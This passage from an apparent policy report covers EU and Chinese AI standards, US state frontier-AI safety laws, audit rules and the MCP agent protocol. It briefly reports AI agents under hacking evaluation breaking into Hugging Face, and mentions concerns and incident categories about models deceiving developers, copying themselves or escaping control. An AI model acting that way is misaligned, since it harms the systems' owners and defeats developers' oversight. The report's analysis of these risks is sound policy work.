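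Formal objections take longer and are open to fewer people. A campaign group or a company that thinks a standard is dangerous has to persuade a government or the Parliament to object. After an objection to a standard for excavators and similar machines, the Commission left the standard in the *Official Journal* but removed the presumption of conformity for its rules on how much the driver can see.

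The Commission can bypass the standards bodies by writing common specifications. The AI Act allows this if CEN and CENELEC reject the Commission's request for a standard, miss the deadline, depart from the request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. It also requires that no suitable standard has already been cited or is expected within a reasonable time. The Commission has used similar powers for medical devices. In 2022, for instance, it set performance requirements for tests that detect HIV and other serious infections.

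In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to adopt common specifications for AI, even though CEN and CENELEC had missed their deadline. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps and said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. As legislators wrote it in 2024, the power to adopt common specifications covers the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties for general-purpose models, but not Article 17. Once the Commission cites a standard on the same subject, it must repeal the overlapping specifications, and the committee's standard replaces them.

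The standard ordinarily changes through revision by CEN and CENELEC, which depends on the people who made the original choice or their successors. The Commission's citation names a specific edition, EN 18286:2026, so companies can rely on that edition until the Commission cites a newer one. The lock-in this creates in law is mild because the Commission can update the reference itself.

The bigger obstacle to withdrawing a standard is the lack of a replacement. EN 18286 took 21 months from the start of drafting to adoption. If the Commission withdrew the citation in 2028, providers would still have to comply with Article 17 but would lose the presumption of conformity, probably for a year or more. Those that had built their procedures around the standard would complain loudly, and with good reason. The Commission is therefore more likely to restrict a flawed standard than to withdraw it. Its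 influence is greatest before the first citation, when no company yet relies on the text.

Most of these powers come from the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 regulation. If the Parliament and the member states agree, later AI standards could come under different rules from those that governed EN 18286.

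## China's security standard for generative AI

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly because the standards were late. China avoided that problem with generative AI. Seven agencies issued rules in July 2023, and within eight months a standards committee had published detailed tests to go with them. The national standard that took effect in November 2025 includes most of those tests but omits the earlier document's passage about AI that might deceive people or help someone make biological weapons.

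### How China writes standards

Chinese national standards are either mandatory (prefix GB) or recommended (prefix GB/T), which means voluntary. The Standardization Law reserves mandatory standards mainly for health, safety, security and basic public administration, and nobody may sell or provide a product or service that fails one. Committees can also publish technical documents, which rank below national standards and need less approval.

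National Technical Committee 260 (TC260) writes China's cybersecurity standards. It belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, guides its work. The CAC therefore influences the tests it later uses as a regulator.

Companies help with the drafting. Of the 35 organisations that wrote the 2024 document on generative AI, 17 were companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Zhipu AI. Of the 41 that drafted the national standard, 23 were companies, now including DeepSeek. Neither list includes a foreign firm. The other drafters were universities and state institutes, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The lists do not show who proposed which clause.

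"China Standards 2035" was a research project that the Standardization Administration and the Chinese Academy of Engineering began in 2018 and finished in early 2020, though Western accounts often treat it as a published plan. Its results fed into the National Standardization Development Outline, which the Communist Party and the government issued in October 2021. The outline calls for faster drafting, a larger role for the market and more Chinese influence abroad. It also sets a goal of adopting at least 85% of international standards, which suggests that China does not simply plan to replace them.

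### From technical document to national standard

TC260 released the first draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in October 2023. It published the finished technical document, numbered TC260-003, under the same title in 2024. A draft national standard followed in May 2024, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated as *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*. The final text, GB/T 45654-2025, is *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. Translators use both "safety" and "security" in the titles because the Chinese word *anquan* means both.

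The central test is the same in both texts:

1. The company writes at least 2,000 questions that could provoke bad answers, covering 31 listed risks.
2. It draws at least 1,000 of them at random and puts them to the model.
3. People or software check whether each answer contains any of the 31 risks.
4. The model passes if at least 90% of the answers contain none.

The test applies to the model's output before any filter removes or rewrites it, so a company cannot pass by adding a strict filter to a model that produces unsafe content.

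| | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | 31, in five groups | The same 31 |
| Sources of training data | Reject if over 5% is illegal or "unhealthy" | Same |
| Manual check of training data | At least 4,000 items, 96% clean | At least 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images, 96% clean |
| Automated check of training data | At least 10% of the data, 98% clean | Same, for each type |
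| Model's answers | 90% clean in three separate checks | 90% clean in two |
| Questions to refuse | At least 95% refused | Same |
| Questions to answer | No more than 5% refused | Same |
| Users who keep entering illegal content | Act after three times in a row or five in a day | Company sets the limit |
| Another company's underlying model | Only if the regulator has it on file | No such clause |
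| Chips and computing supply | Assess whether supply is secure | No such clause |
| Long-term risks | Pay close attention to them | No such clause |
| Models that run on a user's device | No separate rules | Content checks, logs and updates |

The national standard barely changed the numbers from 2024, but it moved the training-data and refusal rates from the main text, where they were requirements, to an appendix of test methods marked "for reference". The list of risks is now marked "for reference" too. The 90% rule for answers and the 5% limit for data sources stayed in the main text.

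That appendix is also the biggest addition. For nearly every requirement, it describes what an assessor should check and find, and when to fail the company. For example, the assessor should interview the person responsible for intellectual property and try out the option that stops a service from training on users' messages. In a note to its translation, CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so fast.

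This continuity is only weak evidence of lock-in through wording, because the same committee wrote both texts 14 months apart and several of the same people led the drafting. They had little reason to discard numbers they had just chosen. They dropped other parts of the 2024 document, so a clause in the first text was not guaranteed to survive.

### Which risks the tests put first

The first of the five groups covers violations of "socialist core values". It includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism and harm to the national image, but also terrorism, pornography and the promotion of violence. The second group covers discrimination, the third covers commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and the fourth covers violations of people's rights. The fifth covers answers too inaccurate or unhelpful for sensitive services such as medical advice.

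Both texts require more testing for the first two groups of risks. A company needs at least 50 test questions on each risk in these groups and at least 20 on each of the others. Its list of blocked keywords must cover the first two groups but need not cover the rest. The list needs at least 200 keywords for each core-values risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The questions that a model must refuse also come from these two groups.

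The weighting affects which models pass. Suppose a company writes 2,000 questions, including the minimum of 400 on core values, and draws 1,000 at random. About 200 of those will concern core values, so a model that gets them all wrong scores at most about 80% and fails. The standard requires only 140 questions in total on the seven risks to people's rights, which include privacy and physical health, so about 70 would be in the sample. A model could get all of those wrong, answer everything else correctly and pass with about 93%.

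A model may refuse no more than 5% of a second set of questions, which must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. It therefore cannot pass by refusing to discuss China at all, and assessors judge similar answers against the core-values list.

A companion standard on training data has the same priorities. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of the draft, notes that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as well as protecting people from physical harm. Content control has been part of Chinese AI standards from the start. The 2023 rules required generated content to uphold socialist core values, and the committee turned that requirement into test questions and percentage thresholds.

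### How filing makes a recommended standard binding

Article 17 of the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services links the standard to the law. It requires any service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and file with the regulator. In practice this includes most chatbots open to the public. SESEC (2024), a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, explains that TC260-003 supplied the standard for that assessment.

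A company tests its service, writes a report and applies to the CAC's provincial office, submitting its keyword list and test questions. Officials can question the model themselves before the national office decides. By the CAC's count, 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024. A company that ignored the standard would have to explain to the regulator why its service was safe anyway.

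TC260 allowed a company to use a different measure if it proved that the measure worked equally well, or to admit that it fell short and describe how it would catch up. But the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of the legal part of that assessment all had to sign an in-house report. An executive who has to sign the report is unlikely to treat the pass rates as only advice.

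The national standard, GB/T 45654, omits these instructions for writing the report, but it remains connected to the regulator: its introduction describes it as support for filing, registration, testing and evaluation. Unlike a harmonised standard in the EU, it creates no presumption of conformity, and the CAC can refuse a filing even if the company passed all its own tests.

### The mandatory standard for labels

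China chose a stricter legal form, a mandatory standard, for labelling AI-generated content. GB 45438-2025 took effect on 1 September 2025, together with new labelling rules from the CAC and three other agencies. It too grew out of softer guidance. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes an earlier TC260 guide on labelling as a supporting document for the 2023 rules.

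GB 45438 requires AI-generated content to carry one label that people can see or hear and another in the file's metadata. On an image whose shorter side is 1,000 pixels, for example, the characters of the visible label must be at least 50 pixels high. An audio file can use a spoken notice or a rhythm of short and long tones that spells "AI" in Morse code. The metadata label records that AI made the content and which company provided the service.

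The hidden labels probably explain why this standard is mandatory. Social media platforms must check uploaded files for them, which works only if every company writes them in the same format. Chatbot companies, by contrast, can use different test questions without causing each other problems. Checking for a label is also easier than judging whether an answer harms the national image.

The legal difference matters most after a service has launched. A company that leaves out a required label breaks a mandatory standard. If the pass rate for a filed chatbot's answers later drops below 90%, the company has missed a recommended target, and the authorities have to rely on the 2023 rules or another law to punish it.

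### Frontier risks outside the tests

In 2024 TC260 told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. It also mentioned AI that could write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The national standard contains none of this. One possible reason is that the committee was writing a test for almost every clause, and an assessor can't measure an instruction to "pay close attention". But the committee could have added questions about weapons to the test bank instead of dropping the subject.

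The standard's 31 risks cover part of the gap. An answer fails if it promotes terrorism or contains anything else that Chinese law prohibits. It is less clear whether an accurate answer would fail if it helped an expert make a pathogen more dangerous without promoting anything. Test questions about these risks would also not reveal whether a model can copy itself to another computer, however many were asked.

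TC260 returned to frontier risks in its AI Safety Governance Framework, a different kind of document from the standard. The first version, from September 2024, mentioned weapons and loss of human control. Version 2.0, from September 2025, says more about both and adds the risks of open-source models, whose flaws spread to the systems built on them. It also proposes grading AI systems by where people use them, how capable they are and how widely they operate.

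The framework is advisory and sets no pass rates. Version 2.0 came out five months after the final text of GB/T 45654, so it widened the official list of concerns without changing the tests for filing. If the CAC wanted to include frontier risks, the early standard would not be much of an obstacle, because no equipment depends on it and the committee could publish another technical document within months.

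### Evidence that the requirements have travelled

The newest possible channel is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries agreed to create in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), eight more joined soon after. Most of the 37 are in Asia, Africa and Latin America and have limited AI technology of their own.

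WAICO's functions include aligning governance rules and technical standards, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. WAICO's council seeks consensus, but without it can decide by two-thirds of the members voting if two-thirds of all members attend. If all 37 countries ratified, 25 would make a quorum and 17 votes could carry a decision. However, the function of aligning standards does not by itself let the council impose one.

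Experts disagree about what WAICO is for. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 argues that it could make China's approach seem normal by training officials and setting standards, though he calls China's bid for leadership more aspirational than impactful so far. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks the organisation mostly combines AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. SESEC considers it unclear whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards.

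China also wants a larger part in formal standards bodies. The industry ministry (MIIT)'s *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024) covers AI standards work at home and abroad. SESEC's *China Advances Cybersecurity with Several New Standards and Revisions* (2025) reports that TC260 announced a Chinese-led international standard that August, but it covers biometric login on mobile devices. The Chinese-led standard on data quality is closer to AI safety, and China's market regulator says the EU has adopted it. That standard describes how to manage data and does not include the 31 risks.

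A foreign law, a government tender or an ISO or ITU draft that reused those risks or pass rates would be direct evidence of spread. Magliveras, SESEC and the experts at CEIAS all discuss China's influence, but none names such a document. Chinese law also doesn't push companies to apply the tests abroad. The 2023 rules still exempt services that are not open to people in mainland China, even though the national standard dropped the 2024 text's reference to the public "within the People's Republic of China". Unlike WAPI, the tests don't affect whether products work together, so foreign companies don't need to adopt them for compatibility.

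Blablová suggests that Chinese norms may instead spread through the models. This is plausible because the 90% test applies to a model's unfiltered answers. Companies therefore have to train acceptable behaviour into their models, and anyone abroad who downloads a model gets that behaviour too.

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, provides some evidence of this. The American search company Perplexity found that the model avoided subjects censored in China or repeated the government's position on them. R1 came out after TC260-003, but older Chinese content laws required similar restraint, so the standard may not have been the cause. DeepSeek had published the model for anyone to modify, so Perplexity was able to undo much of this behavior, and it released a retrained version that February.

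## Safety rules for frontier developers in Europe and the United States

Whereas China's standards committee gave companies a list of risks and a pass rate, lawmakers in Europe and the United States built on safety policies that frontier developers had written for themselves. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, though each law defines this group differently. Their policies, usually called safety frameworks, describe which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

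### How company policies became law

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic modeled the policy's graded safety levels on those used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It promised that if a model became able to substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, the company would pause unless it had stronger safeguards. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

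A few days after DeepMind's announcement, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments but had no power to enforce them.

The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains how. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. The code's first safety commitment is to write a "Safety and Security Framework". The Act treats the code as a stopgap until a harmonised standard exists.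 That could take years, judging by the delays to the standards for high-risk AI systems.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came next. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The governor approved the bill, which Anthropic had endorsed, on 29 September 2025. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill that June, which would have forbidden companies to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's governor negotiated amendments that replaced much of the text with California's wording and dropped the ban.

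Illinois became the third state to use the template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the Senate adopted four amendments and passed the bill by 52 votes to five on 21 May 2026, and the House passed it by 110 to none six days later. Legislators probably could not have moved this quickly if they had needed to write their own definitions.

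### Capability thresholds and incident reports

The frameworks center on the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need more protection. All of the later texts kept the threshold, but the consequences of reaching it differ between them.

| Text | Who sets the threshold | What follows if a model reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Anthropic | Stronger safeguards, or a pause |
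| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Each company, with outside advice | The company keeps the risk below the threshold, if necessary by not developing or releasing the model |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Each company, with at least one level its model has not reached | The company continues only if it judges the risk acceptable |
| California, 2025 | Each large developer | The company describes how it applies safeguards |
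| Illinois, 2026 | Each large developer | Same as California |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a company to describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds", which may have several tiers. It does not set a threshold or require a company to stop when a model crosses one. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. The state laws therefore made the companies' promises enforceable, but left out the strictest promise in the early frameworks, which was to stop when a model crossed a threshold.

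All of these texts let the company choose its own threshold. Legislators had no well-tested number to use instead, because researchers still disagree about how to measure whether a chatbot would really help someone build a biological weapon. Letting companies choose therefore does not necessarily show that early corporate control survived in law.

Copying has worse consequences in incident reporting. The Illinois act's four categories of "critical safety incident" match California's. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or loss of control over a model is reportable only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The other two categories are harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer.

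Under this definition, a company would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model, as long as nobody got hurt. The EU code is broader and requires companies to report serious security breaches, including the theft of model weights, within five days. New York's original bill was also broader, covering thefts that clearly increased the risk of critical harm even if nobody was hurt.

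In July 2026, before the Illinois act took effect, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reported the attack that August. The attack is not known to have injured anyone, so most of the Illinois definition would not apply. It might still count as deception of the developer, but that category excludes evaluations designed to bring out such behaviour, and lawyers could argue either way.

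California allows 15 days for a report, but New York and Illinois shortened the deadline to 72 hours, and Illinois requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Legislators who copied a text could therefore improve it where they saw a reason to. New York's governor accepted the narrower definition as part of a bargain that put a common benchmark ahead of a stricter law. This is lock-in through wording, but any of the three legislatures could end it with a short amendment.

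### The training-compute threshold

A law also has to define which models it covers, usually by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For most language models, a good estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. The factor is six because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model reads the token and about four when the training software works out how to adjust the parameter.

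Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but less than half the American figure of 10²⁶.

The American figure comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share their safety test results. By outside estimates, no model had then used that much. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. But a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 had already used the same number, and laws in California, New York and Illinois later adopted it. The Illinois act also repeats the order's phrase "integer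 or floating-point operations".

The state laws omit the order's second, much lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, and they add conditions of their own. Illinois counts later training as well as the original run, so a developer that uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ to improve it exceeds the main threshold. The heavier duties, including the framework and the audit, apply only if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, so a well-funded start-up could train a model far above the threshold and still avoid them.

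In the EU, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is only presumed to pose systemic risk. A company can argue that its model does not, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold without legislators passing a new act. In California and Illinois, officials can only recommend changes. California's technology department must review the definitions every year from 2027, and the Illinois emergency management agency must include any recommended updates to the state's act in an annual report starting in January 2029.

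Compute is a crude measure of danger, and Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that its relationship to risk is uncertain and changing. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the amount needed halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years, and a model with that ability could fall below a 10²⁶ threshold.

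In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute only as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Its great advantage is that a company can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. A law that covered only models with dangerous abilities would first have to require testing to find out which companies it covered.

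The 10²⁶ threshold has therefore survived mostly because it is convenient. No equipment depends on it, the EU chose a different number without difficulty, and no other measure is clearly better for the purpose. States also have some reason to keep the same threshold, because a state that lowered its own alone would cover models that the other two do not. This would become harmful lock-in if the annual reviews kept recommending a better number and the legislatures kept the old one to match each other.

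### How the laws refer to standards

The Illinois act requires a company to describe its approach to incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into its framework, but it names no specific technical standard. California's law uses the same words, according to the legislative digest in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Colorado's 2024 law, by contrast, named ISO/IEC 42001.

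The open wording never needs updating, but it requires very little. A company could comply by explaining that it has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 for management and its own methods for everything else. The clause gives industry practice the same standing as formal standards, although nobody has to approve a "best practice" or hear objections to it. One likely source of such practices is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies wrote or inspired the frameworks that the laws require, and they can now help decide what counts as good practice.

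Later guidance can narrow such choices. The EU code requires companies to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets this commitment, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and turns it into a detailed checklist. The Illinois act covers the same subject in a single line about "internal governance practices".

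Federal rules could also replace much of the Illinois act if they include equivalent requirements for incident reporting and independent audits. The state's emergency management agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that meets this condition. A developer that declares it will follow the designated document then complies with the state act to the extent that it meets the federal requirements.

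### Who will write the audit criteria

Illinois added an audit requirement to the template. Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this the first such requirement in any state. California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires anyone to hire one.

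| | Illinois act | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main date | Audits start on 1 January 2028 | State publishes criteria by 1 January 2028 | State opens a register by 1 January 2029 |
| Who must have an audit | Large frontier developers | Nobody | Nobody |
| What it regulates | The yearly audit of a developer | Which auditors can call themselves state-designated | Registration, conduct and independence of auditors |
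| Who chooses the method | The auditor | Each auditor proposes its own | The auditor |

No public body in Illinois is responsible for writing the audit criteria. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American financial auditing, that phrase refers to detailed rules from the accountants' professional association. AI auditing has nothing comparable, although ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules for auditors who certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. The first auditors will have to decide for themselves how many records to sample, how to test a company's controls and what counts as having "substantially complied".

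The audits are also narrow in scope. Auditors check whether the company has met its duties and followed its own framework, and they assess its internal controls. A company with a lenient threshold can pass if it applies that threshold consistently, as it can with ISO/IEC 42001 certification. An audit could still expose a company that ignores its own rules, because the company must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

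Control over California's criteria changed hands several times before SB 813 passed. In the first version, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have licensed private organisations to certify models as safe. Courts would have presumed, unless someone proved otherwise, that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. This resembles the EU's presumption of conformity, except that competing private bodies would have written the rules.

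Legislators replaced that plan with a state commission. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the commission would have written two sets of standards for auditors, a minimum based on California law and a more demanding set reflecting emerging best practice. That June, Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic funder, supported the bill and AB 1405 together as a "thoughtful and durable framework". Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and both sets of standards. The Senate approved the amended bill six days later by 37 votes to none, and the governor signed it on 9 September.

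The final law gives the work to the Government Operations Agency, an existing part of the state government. The agency must decide what qualifies an auditor as an "independent verification organization", taking existing standards into account, and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, describes the result as a voluntary, flexible framework.

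The audits may be less voluntary in practice. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court must treat an audit against one of the standards identified under the law as relevant, though not conclusive, so a company's lawyers could reasonably advise getting one.

AB 1405 covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. From January 2029, auditors must register before offering or carrying out these audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors may not have interests that would impair their independence or take a job with a company while auditing it. Accountants with a state licence are exempt from some of these requirements, which makes it easier for large accounting firms to enter the market.

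The timing of the Illinois and California requirements could give a few auditors lasting influence. Illinois companies will need auditors in 2028, just as California's agency finishes its first criteria and a year before California's register must open. The agency must revise its criteria as industry practice develops, and the most relevant practice will be what the first Illinois auditors did. Their checklists may therefore become a standard, although nobody elected them or gave them a mandate to write one.

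Auditors will find it hard to be independent of developers, because few organisations can examine a frontier model and they often need the developer's help. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a press article on the senator's website, reports that METR investigated the Hugging Face attack using about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided free for its own systems. METR used a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. Illinois bars an auditor with a financial interest in the company, but the act leaves open whether free access on this scale would count. If OpenAI had charged full price, only the richest investigators could have afforded the work.

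### A legal minimum or a premature standard?

The argument for codifying the frameworks early is that companies can withdraw a voluntary promise whenever it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic did so in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, which dropped the pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). OpenAI had already reserved the right, in April 2025, to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

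A company under competitive pressure might accept a stricter rule if a law made its rivals follow it too. But the state laws would not have prevented Anthropic's change. California's law was already in force in February 2026, and it does not require companies to pause. Anthropic had also published a separate framework to comply with that law, so the pledge in its voluntary policy was probably never enforceable. Even a pledge in the legal framework would not have been permanent. Under the Illinois act, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's approval.

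A large developer cannot drop the framework itself, the reports on new models, the reporting of incidents or, in Illinois, the audit. It also must not mislead the public about the risks or retaliate against employees who report a serious danger. These duties are useful, but they mostly produce information, which helps only if a regulator, a customer or a journalist acts on it. Wilson Sonsini notes that in each of the three states, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties.

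The opposing view is that nobody yet knows how to audit AI well, and that a law written now will favour whichever methods already exist. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, made this case against SB 813 the day after the August amendments. It argued that California was creating state-designated auditors before deciding which uses of AI needed an audit or what an audit should examine. It wanted governments to rely on ISO/IEC and other international standards, and preferred that companies run their own risk-management programmes and impact assessments.

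The Alliance clearly stands to benefit from self-assessment, and two of its objections are in tension. It warned that the state might favor particular methods too soon, but it also complained that the bill set too few minimum qualifications for auditors and no criteria for judging their methods. The second objection is stronger. The final law lets applicants propose their own methods and requires the agency to revise its criteria regularly, so the agency is more likely to designate a weak auditor than to exclude an excellent method.

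OpenAI's experience in 2026 is better evidence for caution. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company would revise its framework after the attack. If a statute had fixed the wording of the 2023 frameworks, the revision would have been slower, or the company would have had two sets of rules. The state laws avoided this by requiring a framework without dictating its content.

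Early rules can also favour incumbents by raising costs for newcomers, though this is less of a concern here because the revenue test exempts start-ups earning less than $500 million a year from audits. Established companies benefit more directly from influencing the rules' content. They supply the "industry-consensus best practices", and their engineers have guaranteed seats in California's working groups. The law also guarantees seats for safety experts, but doesn't specify how many or who will pay for their time.

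### Standards bodies and safety institutes

If legislators don't specify the methods, someone else has to develop them. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, propose that formal standards bodies and faster institutions share this work. They interviewed 50 people who write or use AI standards, using harmful bias in large language models as a test case. The interviewees valued the reputation and broad membership of bodies such as ISO, but found them slow and poorly suited to questions of values. With a few exceptions such as ISO/IEC 42001, companies had made little use of international AI standards, partly because industry groups and government institutes were already publishing similar guidance.

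Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal bodies should handle "trailing-edge" problems, where experts largely agree, and form partnerships with newer institutions for "leading-edge" technical details. For biological weapons, for example, an ISO standard could require a developer to set a threshold, test each model before release and keep the results. A government institute could maintain the test questions and replace them every few months. Some questions would have to stay secret so that developers could not train a model to pass and nobody could learn from them. ISO could hardly maintain such questions, since it publishes its standards and usually reviews them only every five years.

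AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up since 2023 to test advanced models, are the obvious partners in setting standards. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) argues that they combine technical expertise with public authority, which neither companies nor most ministries can do. Unlike ISO and IEC, they also do not depend on selling standards.

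Fort compares three groups of countries in which the institutes could work. The mostly rich democracies that signed a declaration at the Seoul summit have the expertise and could respond quickly, but would have little legitimacy elsewhere. Fort considers them best placed to agree on safety thresholds. A group that included both the United States and China would be slower but could build trust, perhaps by agreeing on plans for responding to incidents. The widest group, modelled on the membership of ISO/IEC's AI committee, would have the most legitimacy but would be the slowest and have the least expertise. Fort suggests this group for work on shared methods of finding out what happens inside a model (interpretability).

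These ratings are judgements, and the first shows a problem. A threshold sets how much danger the public must accept, so it needs legitimacy more than almost any other part of a standard, yet Fort assigns it to the group with the least legitimacy. The two-part arrangement helps if the wider body decides what level of protection a test must show and the institute decides only how to measure it. In practice these decisions are hard to separate, because an institute that replaces difficult questions with easy ones lowers the required level of protection, whatever the standard says.

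Institutes also depend on the government of the day. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias, which Roberts and Ziosi had used as their test case. The American institute became CAISI that year and also changed its priorities. If a standards body relied on one institute for its tests, that institute could stop maintaining them. It would be safer to accept tests from several institutes and publish criteria for replacing one.

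Roberts and Ziosi caution that their findings on bias may not apply to other subjects. Disputes about bias are partly about what fairness means, while much of the difficulty with weapons or hacking is measurement, where a technical institute can contribute more. The case for a partnership is therefore probably stronger for catastrophic risks than for bias. A partnership would also require no new legislation in Illinois, where an auditor can already treat an institute's published test as a "best practice" and a developer can cite it in its framework without waiting for an ISO standard.

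## Protocols that connect AI agents

Anthropic, whose safety policy became a model for state laws, also wrote the most widely used protocol for connecting AI agents to other software. An agent protocol is a shared format for an agent's requests to tools, databases and other agents. Without a protocol, a company with 10 AI applications and 20 tools might need 200 separate connectors. A shared protocol reduces this to 30 implementations, one for each application and tool. This saving gives everyone a reason to stay with the protocol that others already use, so compatibility matters here as it did for Wi-Fi.

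### One request, step by step

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the part of an AI application that communicates with it. Suppose someone asks an agent to delete three old invoices from a company's file store. Under the version of July 2026, the exchange could go like this:

1. The client asks the server for its list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description and the inputs it accepts.
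2. The AI model reads the list, picks a tool for deleting files and fills in the names of the three invoices.
3. The client sends the call to the server with an access token, a string of characters that shows what the user has allowed.
4. The token covers only reading, so the server refuses and names the missing permission, "files:write". The client sends the user to a login page to approve it and receives a new token.
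5. The client repeats the call. The server replies with a question for the user: "Delete 3 files?"
6. The user agrees, and the client sends the call again with the answer. The server deletes the files and returns the result to the model.

The permission and the question come from examples in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) and a release announcement on the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The model only chooses what to ask for. The checks in steps 4 and 5 can stop it, but the specification leaves both checks to the developer.

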